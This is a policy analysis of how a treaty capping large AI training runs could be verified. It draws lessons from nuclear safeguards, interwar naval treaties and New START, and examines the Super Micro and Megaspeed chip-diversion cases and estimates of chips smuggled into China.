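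The IAEA then spent five years reappraising its system, according to *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, and its board approved the new protocol in May 1997. Under it, inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces there to check for particles of uranium or plutonium. But each country has to adopt the protocol separately, and many have not. Even where it applies, the IAEA is slow to reach a conclusion. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries with both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

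### North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and on May 4 it declared its nuclear material. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). North Korea said the plutonium came from damaged fuel rods that it had reprocessed only once, in 1990. Reprocessing means dissolving used reactor fuel to extract the plutonium. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the foreign minister told American visitors the IAEA could "see anything it likes".

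By July the laboratory results contradicted the declaration. The mix of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. After reprocessing, one of those isotopes decays into americium at a known rate, so a sample also shows roughly when the reprocessing took place. Plutonium and waste from one batch should match, but the samples did not. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had reprocessed fuel several times and must have more plutonium than it had declared. The agency could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms, and it counts eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

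Waste from the other rounds might have settled the question. American satellite images showed two structures that looked like waste stores, which North Korea had tried to hide with trees and other camouflage. IAEA officials entered one building in September but saw only the part above ground, and later learned that it had a lower level. North Korea refused further visits, saying that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on a third party's intelligence. In a statement circulated by the United Nations (1995), it blamed the mismatch on an IAEA calculation error and on solution from a basic experiment moving into the waste tank.

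According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency formally demanded a special inspection in North Korea on February 9, 1993. North Korea announced on March 12 that it would leave the NPT, and on April 1 the agency's board found it in violation. The Security Council's response was to "invite" North Korea to comply.

Inspectors had found the discrepancy in about two months but never resolved it. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that nobody could reconstruct the fuel's history. A deal with the United States that October froze the program in return for reactors and fuel oil, but put off access to the suspected waste stores for at least five years. As Fischer reads it, Washington decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea already had, as long as it made no more. North Korea later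 left the NPT and, in 2006, tested a nuclear weapon.

The missing plutonium predated the agreement, as do the 6,000 chips Arden's contractor bought. Inspectors could check North Korea's history against physical samples, but an ordinary AI chip keeps no comparable trace of the work it did last year.

### Warships between the wars

The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 limited the size, guns and total tonnage of the great powers' large warships. New battleships could displace no more than 35,000 tons and cruisers no more than 10,000. Each government reported the displacement of its own ships, and nobody had a right to inspect them.

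Countries could count each other's battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build, mostly in the open. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspection of numbers and gun sizes was "clearly unnecessary". Weight was harder to check, because a cruiser 10% over the weight limit looks much like a legal one.

Several navies took advantage of this. Italy's *Gorizia*, nominally a 10,000-ton cruiser, displaced more than 11,000 tons. The British found out when an accident forced the ship into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, about five years after its completion, but they did not pursue the matter. Germany, which had accepted a 35,000-ton limit in agreements with Britain, built the *Bismarck* almost a fifth over the limit and kept its true displacement secret.

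The Admiralty expected spies to miss small breaches of the naval treaties' limits, but it was not very worried because large ones would be easy to detect. It was mostly right. The treaties held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, though governments kept spending on other arms. They broke down when Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934. Japan waited until the limits had lapsed before starting the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

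That tolerance suits a limit where a small violation gives only a small advantage, as when an extra thousand tons gave Italy a somewhat better cruiser. Arden hid less than 6% of its chips, but they are enough for a training run at the treaty ceiling, and then a larger one. A treaty could tolerate small errors, much as the naval treaties did, if it capped only the total number of chips, but not if it capped the size of training runs.

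### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, is the best example of verification that worked. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads. Each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers with their locations, kept the list up to date, and accepted up to 18 inspections a year at declared bases. Inspectors counted the warheads on a missile by looking at its opened front end, where a soft cover hid the design but showed how many objects were underneath. Each side also used satellites to look for anything missing from the other's list.

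The first US-Soviet agreements limiting strategic arms, signed in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote monitoring because the Soviet Union refused inspections. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty introduced inspectors for medium-range missiles, and the first START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range ones. The three treaties with extensive inspections have produced one allegation of serious secret cheating. In 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a medium-range missile, about five years after the missile's development began. Baker tentatively judges that this was soon enough, since Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation.

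New START had no comparable scandal. The United States and Russia had both completed the required cuts by 2018, and the United States repeatedly certified that Russia was complying. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the decline of arms control on domestic politics that punish compromise, new weapons that are harder to balance, and rivalries among three or more powers. He also notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 while Russia was complying with it. The treaty had earlier survived a Soviet violation. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that the Soviet Union violated it by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that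 the two countries still negotiated the INF Treaty before settling the dispute.

Good inspections would therefore protect a compute treaty against secret violations but not against withdrawal. Inspectors leave the chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start a banned training run the same week.

### Chips compared with plutonium and battleships

| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Battleships | AI chips |
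|---|---|---|---|
| Size of a serious violation | Eight kilograms of plutonium | One ship | Thousands of chips |
| Signature | Radiation and stray particles | Years in a shipyard | Heat and power use, but only while running |
| Legitimate uses | Power, research and medicine | None outside navies | Very many, in ordinary data centers |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | About 20 years | A few years |
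| Counting | By measurement, with some error | By eye, except for weight | One by one, by serial number |

The biggest advantage chips have over nuclear material is that they are easier to count. Some of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is liquid in pipes, so inspectors have to estimate the amount, whereas a chip is either in its rack or not. Inspectors also don't need to check every chip. If 5,000 of 100,000 declared chips were missing, checking 45 serial numbers at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If 1,000 were missing, it would take about 230 checks. The IAEA uses this kind of sampling for nuclear material and aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive kinds. Sampling fails if the host can fake serial numbers, and it cannot find chips that were never declared.

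Arden's 6,000 chips would fill about 750 servers and draw at least seven megawatts, making them far more conspicuous than a few kilograms of metal but much less so than a battleship. They would also look like any other servers. Baker sees no obvious AI counterpart to the uranium particles that reveal an enrichment plant. An inspector who wipes a wall and finds enriched uranium where there should be none has strong evidence of a violation, but one who finds a room full of chips still has to establish whose they are and what they run.

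Chips become obsolete quickly, which helps the verifier somewhat. Plutonium that North Korea hid in 1992 would still work in a bomb today, while chips hidden that long ago would be worthless. A cheat who wants to keep up has to go on buying chips, and each purchase is another chance to be caught. But if a treaty also stopped everyone else from getting better chips, an old hidden stock would lose its value more slowly.

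AI also resembles nuclear weapons in where its bottleneck lies. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that monitors concentrate on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium because it takes large, visible plants, while a state can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory. Chip production is an even narrower bottleneck than uranium enrichment, but a treaty would come after factories had already shipped millions of chips.

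### Which of Baker's lessons hold up

Baker considers rules on large-scale training, verified through mechanisms built into the chips, and identifies three main obstacles: secrecy, cost and a lack of precedent. Baker claims that, with enough preparation, none would be worse than obstacles states have already overcome in nuclear arms control.

The claim about cost looks sound. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips in data centers would cost about the same or less. There were far fewer AI data centers when Baker made that estimate, but even ten times that amount would be small next to what companies spend building them. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the chip mechanisms, which Baker treats as a separate problem.

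Earlier arms control offers only a partial precedent for protecting secrets during AI inspections. Governments have let foreign inspectors stand near centrifuges and missiles, with escorts and covers to protect the designs, so they could presumably let inspectors count chips. But nuclear inspectors never had to establish what a computer had been doing, which Baker lists among the differences between nuclear and AI verification. The argument from precedent therefore depends on engineers first inventing a secure, private way to check what chips have been used for.

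Baker advises starting with a limited system and strengthening it later, as happened with every one of the strongest nuclear systems. But Allison and Herzog observe that detection tends to improve in bursts after a crisis, while the technology that helps proliferators improves steadily. The IAEA could take six years to respond to Iraq's weapons program because the war had stopped the program before it produced a bomb. A compute verifier might not discover its first failure until a model had already been trained, and six years is longer than most AI chips stay competitive. As a remedy, Baker suggests writing flexible powers into the first agreement. In the 1990s, the IAEA could adopt some new techniques by majority vote, and those spread years faster than the changes that needed ratification.

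Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and routine inspections did not lead the agency to the facilities in any of them. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, and the tip about Syria came after Israel had bombed the reactor. In Iraq, it took a war to expose the facilities. This lesson applies almost unchanged to AI. Inspectors are good at checking a list and at confirming a suspicion in a way that other countries will believe, but they usually depend on someone else to raise the suspicion first.

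### What the record leaves out

Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but they have also had few known tests. The clearest are Russia's banned missile and some undeclared nuclear work in Iran. Even a system with only a 50% chance of catching each violation would catch both one time in four. An earlier, weaker system faced more attempted violations and did badly, missing secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

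The sample of past treaties is also skewed toward weapons that are easy to monitor, because governments tend to sign treaties only when they expect to be able to check compliance. Since nobody has signed a treaty on compute, it may be more like aircraft, which the interwar powers never managed to limit, than battleships, which they did.

The record's main limitation is that it contains only the concealment that somebody discovered. Baker thinks that few secret nuclear programs have escaped notice, because a bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and because new leaders often reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because a government that had secretly trained a powerful model might gain most by keeping it secret and using it for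 intelligence work or weapons research.

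## Court cases and investigations: how controlled chips went missing

American officials have searched for hidden AI chips, though no treaty inspector has yet done so. The United States requires a license to send advanced AI chips to China, and prosecutors have charged several people with conspiring to send them there without one. The accused had a lot of money at stake, and the checks they faced were ordinary paperwork, audits and site visits. Most of the details come from indictments, so they are allegations, and some may be shown to be wrong at trial.

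### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, of San Jose, California, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert those servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development at Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

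The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers Company-1 bought. Prosecutors say most of them ended up in China, but the only amount they tie to a particular period is about $510 million, diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the whole purchase at roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. At that rate, $510 million buys about 29,000 H100e, which could reach Arden's ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in ten days.

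The first check on these sales was paperwork. Company-1 allegedly named itself as the end user and supported this with false documents. As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang then worked to get the holds lifted, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

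Asking about space was sensible, but the lease was poor evidence because the suspect supplied it. Running 80,000 chips takes 100 megawatts or more, so the local electricity company could have provided better evidence. Company-1 presumably had too little power for that many chips, which would have been suspicious, just as the unusually large power supply at Iraq's Tarmiya plant was.

In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse rented by Company-1. Prosecutors say that the real servers had already left for China and that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas. During one audit, according to the California television station KEYT, an auditor was off-site enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers.

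The Commerce Department did its own check in December 2025. To prepare for it, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas, and surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* treats the episode as an illustration of how export controls work in practice. That may be fair for the company audits, but the Justice Department describes only an attempt to deceive the government's inspectors. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying in December 2026 that the investigation had lasted more than a year. It had probably begun by the time the inspectors arrived, so they may have had a good idea of what they would find.

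The March announcement does not explain what first led investigators to Company-1. Epoch AI mentions that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, reports that Super Micro's board commissioned an investigation in 2024, after the company's auditor resigned. The investigation found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls, but it covered only 11 export transactions that the auditor had noted, so it revealed little about the others. The alleged scheme began that same year.

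### The December charges

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of servers for Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, and for its customers in China, used his own companies as a front, and coordinated the shipments. They also allege that Megaspeed claims to run an honest cloud business while helping to divert Nvidia technology to China, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

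The new charges show a different weakness from the replica servers. According to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the court papers, Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass Super Micro's checks, and Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf. If this is true, the compliance staff had identified the right customer, but their hold covered only orders in Megaspeed's name, and the next order came in under another company's name.

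Only one of the four men has admitted guilt:

| Person or company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial |
| Chang | Charged, and a fugitive |
| Sun | Pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to violate export control laws |
| Shao | Charged, and a fugitive, probably in China |
| Super Micro | Not charged. It calls itself a victim, says the men broke its policies, and is cooperating |
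| Megaspeed | Not a defendant, but under criminal investigation. It says it is a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry |

Sun's plea makes it much harder to dismiss the case as a misunderstanding about paperwork, but it does not prove that Liaw took part in the scheme or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

### Megaspeed's 50,000 chips

Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the imports, that Nvidia's count did not cover. Epoch AI assumes that most of them were newer models and converts them to about 111,000 H100e.

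Diversion to China could explain the gap, but so could several innocent explanations. Some chips may have arrived after Nvidia's count, been in storage, or been in buildings Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed could also have sold some to another company outside China. Part of the gap may be error, because one total comes from import figures and the other from converting racks into chips. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the 50,000 reached China.

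Investigators could use serial numbers to distinguish between these explanations. If they compared the numbers in the import records with those at the sites, they would have a list of the specific chips that are missing, and could ask Megaspeed for the sales contract, warehouse receipt or delivery date for each one. Without such a list, the 50,000 is a shortfall in the accounts that isn't linked to any location.

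In this case, the seller's site count and the import figures together exposed the gap, but the response was slow. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The first charges naming Megaspeed came a year and a half after that, and The Intelligencer's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that the criminal investigation of the company continues.

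The 50,000 chips may overlap with the Super Micro total, so adding the two could count some chips twice. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that Megaspeed and Company-1 were probably different firms, because Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia directly and from another server maker. But the December indictment alleges that Megaspeed was also getting Super Micro servers through intermediaries.

#### What Jensen Huang told the Senate

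Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, five days before the new charges. He said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) also reports the claim that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from the "customer's customer's customer". According to a Fortune headline that Oreskovic links to, Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed for refusing to open some boxes.

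In December 2025, Nvidia called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. A year later, its CEO, Jensen Huang, told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Jensen Huang also acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former head of Megaspeed. The affair continued after Nvidia had blacklisted the company. Blanche has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law, and the indictment does not accuse Alice Huang of wrongdoing. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement, according to *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* (Combs, 2026).

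The remark about the customer's customer's customer is probably right, and it undercuts the assurance that came with it. If Nvidia cannot see where its chips go after the first buyers, its failure to find evidence of diversion is only weak evidence that there was none.

### What a visit establishes

An inspector who counts labeled boxes in a warehouse learns how many were there that day. It takes more checking to find out whether the machines inside work, are the ones the manufacturer sold, and will still be there next week.

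Some of this is easy to fix. If every machine in a warehouse is a replica, an inspector could read every sticker without finding out, but would find out by switching on a single machine. If only half were replicas, an inspector who switched on four machines chosen at random would find at least one replica 94% of the time. The inspector has to choose the machines, and should ideally read an identifier from inside the chip instead of one printed on the case.

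Visitors also tend to check only what they came to check. Epoch AI describes a broker calling himself William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia to make sure the equipment was properly installed. A technician checking the cooling and cabling has no particular reason to ask who the real customer is, and Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in that order as diverted despite the visit.

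Even a perfect inspector would only have discovered that the chips were missing, because the audits came too late. The $510 million worth of servers were gone by mid-May 2025, and the company's audit came in August and the government's in December. If Arden had received those servers and put them to work immediately, it could have finished about nine training runs at the treaty ceiling before the first audit and about twenty before the second.

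Continuous custody means tracking each chip from the factory until it is scrapped. At every handover, the sender and the receiver would each record the chip's identity, and a verifier would compare the two records. Seals and cameras would monitor the chips between handovers. A replica would be hard to pass off because it would have no history, and the verifier would learn of a missing server at the next handover or broken seal instead of at the next audit. On the route prosecutors describe, custody would have broken when the logistics firm repacked the servers.

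The chain of custody has to stay unbroken through every repair, resale and move, and after one long gap everything has to be counted again. Maintaining it also requires cooperation from the owner and usually from the host government, which an exporting country cannot rely on. Chips that report their own location could replace some of the seals and paperwork if the technology proves reliable, but neither method would reveal what the chips were running.

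### Who has a reason to look

Every check in these cases depended on someone who would gain little by finding a problem and sometimes could lose a lot.

Sellers make money from suspicious customers too. Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal 2024, with $99.7 million in purchases, according to Fortune (2026), and it later bought far more. Liaw was responsible for bringing in business, and he and his wife owned 2.6% of Super Micro. Prosecutors say he pressed compliance staff to "speed up their compliance review". In July 2025, he allegedly texted Shao, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" When a compliance officer blocks such an order, the company immediately loses a sale, but nobody sees the scandal that was avoided.

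Companies risk serious consequences for breaking export rules, but that did not stop the alleged scheme. Super Micro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting equipment to Iran, and a defense lawyer told Gerut that compliance failures on the scale now alleged can be fatal to a company. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, concludes that companies have a limited ability to police themselves. Self-policing did work in part, because Super Micro's compliance staff flagged both Company-1 and Megaspeed. However, they seem to have lacked the authority to act on their suspicions against a co-founder.

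The intermediary earns the difference between the legal price and the price in China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For $510 million worth of servers shipped over a few weeks, that would be a markup of $255 million to $510 million, before costs, split among everyone involved. The charges against Shao carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison, which is a heavy penalty, but the United States has so far been unable to arrest two of the four men charged. As with unpunished treaty violations, this makes the next intermediary harder to deter.

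Buyers in China run the least risk. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, as Epoch AI points out, so a buyer may lose a deposit or overpay but has little to fear from local police. The higher price also indicates how much the controls restrict supply, since buyers would not pay double for a chip they could get directly from the manufacturer.

Host countries have little reason to enforce American rules. Data centers bring them investment, and a server that passes through on its way to China does them no obvious harm. The Next Web quotes analysts who say that Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and Thailand have historically "lacked the enforcement infrastructure or political will" to monitor re-exports closely. Signing a treaty would give those countries more reason to enforce the rules, which would then be partly their own, but they would still have to pay for enforcement that mostly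 benefits others.

The Bureau of Industry and Security is the one party whose job is to find violations. Its budget rose by 23% from a small base for fiscal 2026, with money set aside for semiconductor enforcement. More staff would help, but finding the servers and getting access before they are moved is harder than counting the chips, and it requires investigators abroad and cooperation from other governments. At eight chips to a server, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers. An inspector who spent two minutes on each server could check them all in about 14 weeks, or a random sample in a day or two.

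The agency's government also has mixed motives. In December 2025, the United States began to let Nvidia sell some less powerful chips to China under license, in return for 25% of the revenue. Legal sales may well reduce demand for smuggled chips, but they also give the government income from the trade its inspectors police and make it harder for companies to judge how seriously the government takes the remaining limits.

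### The schemes that stayed hidden

Courts have established much less than the headline figures suggest. One of the firmer numbers comes from the case of a company called Hao Global and a defendant named Hsu. Both were awaiting sentence when the Department of Justice announced charges against two more people. Epoch AI puts the shipments at 1,776 H100s, which are believed to have reached China, according to the plea deal. That is about 1% of the H100 equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to the Super Micro case.

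The number of prosecutions also doesn't measure how many chips went missing. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship through Thailand. They were charged even though those chips may never have left the seller.

A scheme enters the record only if someone notices it. The Super Micro case involved American executives, payments through New York banks, a warehouse with cameras and many text messages, all of which gave prosecutors plenty of evidence to use. A smaller or more careful operation, or one run by a government with its own purchasing office, would leave less evidence. Epoch AI observes that all the diversion cases known so far went through middlemen. Smugglers may need middlemen, or using them may make smugglers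 more likely to be caught. Nobody knows what share of schemes the authorities have found, so the total number of smuggled chips has to be estimated statistically.

Long-running schemes are easier to catch than single shipments. If a smuggler had a 10% chance of exposure each quarter, the chance over two years would be 57%, and one seized phone could reveal the earlier shipments. Such late exposure helps prosecutors more than it would help a treaty verifier, who needs to find the chips before a training run finishes. The Justice Department did not mention any recovered servers in its March announcement.

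## Statistical estimates of how many chips are unaccounted for

Analysts estimate the total number of smuggled chips by scaling up from known cases or from what dealers sell in China. In the most detailed estimate, Epoch AI calculates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute, but the true figure could well be half or twice that. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, which American rules generally allow.

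### Scaling up from known cases

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts from twelve alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The diversions range from a student with six older chips to the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases, which make up almost 90% of the total.

Some of these chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then cuts the total by about a fifth to allow for inaccurate reports. With the middle value of each range, the estimate falls from 282,000 H100e to about 150,000.

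The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has been discovered. At 25%, close to the median Epoch AI uses, 150,000 detected H100e would mean a total of 600,000. The full calculation is a simulation that repeats these steps many times, drawing each input at random from its range. It gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% chance that the total lies between 180,000 and 1.6 million.

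Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on estimates that authorities detect 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, and set it higher than for some other illegal trades because one arrest can expose years of earlier shipments. The main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The choice matters more than anything else in the calculation:

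| Detection rate | Total if 150,000 H100e of the alleged diversions are real | Total if all 282,000 are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 1.1 million |
| 33% | 450,000 | 850,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 | 350,000 |

Epoch AI's claim that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000 is too strong. After the discounts, any detection rate above 50% puts the total below 300,000, and Epoch AI's own interval for this method starts at 180,000.

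The Super Micro indictment alone more than doubles the estimate, from about 275,000 H100e to 600,000. But it might mean that investigators catch a larger share of smuggled chips than analysts had assumed. If the true total were 275,000, they would have detected about 55% of it, which is also within the range that Epoch AI considers plausible. Large schemes are probably easier to discover than small ones, too, in which case dividing the chips in the two giant cases by a 25% detection rate exaggerates how many remain hidden.

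### Scaling up from China's dealers

The second estimate starts with dealers in China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. Multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells gives the size of the visible market.

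*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had already used this method for 2024, and Epoch AI reused most of the paper's numbers. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that each usually sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. A typical dealer would sell about 1,600, so 75 of them would sell 120,000, but a few very large dealers raise the total.

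Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without using a dealer. Epoch AI guesses that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips, and scales up its dealer estimate to include the rest. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Double counting may inflate the estimate if dealers sell chips to one another.

The 82% figure is based on private smuggling, where sellers need to find customers. A government hiding chips from treaty inspectors could buy through its own front companies and never advertise. Counting dealers would then reveal almost nothing about how many chips the government had.

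Epoch AI combined the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one value from each and averaging them, giving more weight to the estimate based on known cases. The result was 660,000 chips, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval because a high draw from one estimate is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower interval is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated mistakes, but five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. If only one of the two estimates is right and nobody knows which, the combined interval should be about as wide as the original ones.

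A verifier also can't learn much about cluster sizes from a national total. If all 660,000 H100e were in one cluster, they could reach Arden's ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in under 11 hours. But one dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and 300 H100s would take more than two and a half years to reach the ceiling. The 2,400 H100s in the order that the broker William arranged would take four months. A few orders of that size would matter far more to a verifier than hundreds of small ones.

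### How independent the estimates are

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could be as low as 10,000 or as high as several hundred thousand. In 2023 they had given even odds that the number would exceed 12,500 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Besides using news reports, they searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If those averages held for all the listings, the total would be almost 100,000 chips. They warn that some listings are probably fake and that the largest sales probably never appear on such sites.

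*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, took their 2024 figure and added a simulation for 2025. The table compares the results in H100 equivalents (H100e), with 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (17,500–780,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (193,500–1.3 million) |
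| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows differ for 2024 only because Epoch AI converted the 2024 CNAS estimate to H100e by assuming that about a third of the chips were older, slower A100s, while ChinaTalk treated every chip as an H100. For 2025, Epoch AI's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because Epoch AI assumes that about half the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

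The three estimates share too many sources and assumptions to confirm one another. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS number, and Epoch AI uses the CNAS assumptions about dealers. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI also rely on the Super Micro case. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of that case. If the CNAS assumptions about dealers are wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

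ChinaTalk also gets the interval for its total by adding the two years' low ends and adding their high ends. This makes the interval too wide, unless an error in one year always comes with a similar error in the next.

A check from the demand side should be more independent. The second half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much AI work Chinese companies do, then calculates how many chips that work requires. The result, 2.8 million H100e including rented chips, almost exactly matches the newsletter's total for legal purchases, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and rentals. The two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished.

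Still, the match is weak evidence, because the demand estimate depends heavily on the assumption that 20% of the fleet is at work at any moment. Assuming 16% instead would raise the estimate by 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's whole estimate of smuggling. The calculation also seems to allow for idle chips twice, since it divides the number of chips answering users' requests by 55% to allow for idle time, then divides the result by 20%. Dividing only the number of chips at work by 20% would give about 1.4 million H100e.

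### Possible double counting

Epoch AI counted Megaspeed's missing chips separately from those of Company-1, the front company in the Super Micro case. Some chips may be in both totals, because the December 2026 charges appear to connect the two cases, as Oreskovic writes.

A chip is counted twice only if Company-1 bought it and Megaspeed imported it, but Nvidia did not find it at Megaspeed's sites. A connection between the people involved does not show that any chip meets these conditions. Inquisitr describes an alleged order for more than 1,000 servers that was supposed to go through a Japanese company. At eight chips per server, that would be at least 8,000 chips, or 20,000 H100e if they were B200s. If neither Company-1's purchases nor Megaspeed's import records include these chips, Epoch AI missed them.

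In the worst case, all 50,000 of Megaspeed's missing chips were also among Company-1's purchases. The alleged diversions would then fall from 282,000 H100e to 171,000, and the estimated total at a 25% detection rate would fall from 600,000 to about 440,000. Raising the detection rate from 25% to 40% would change the estimate more.

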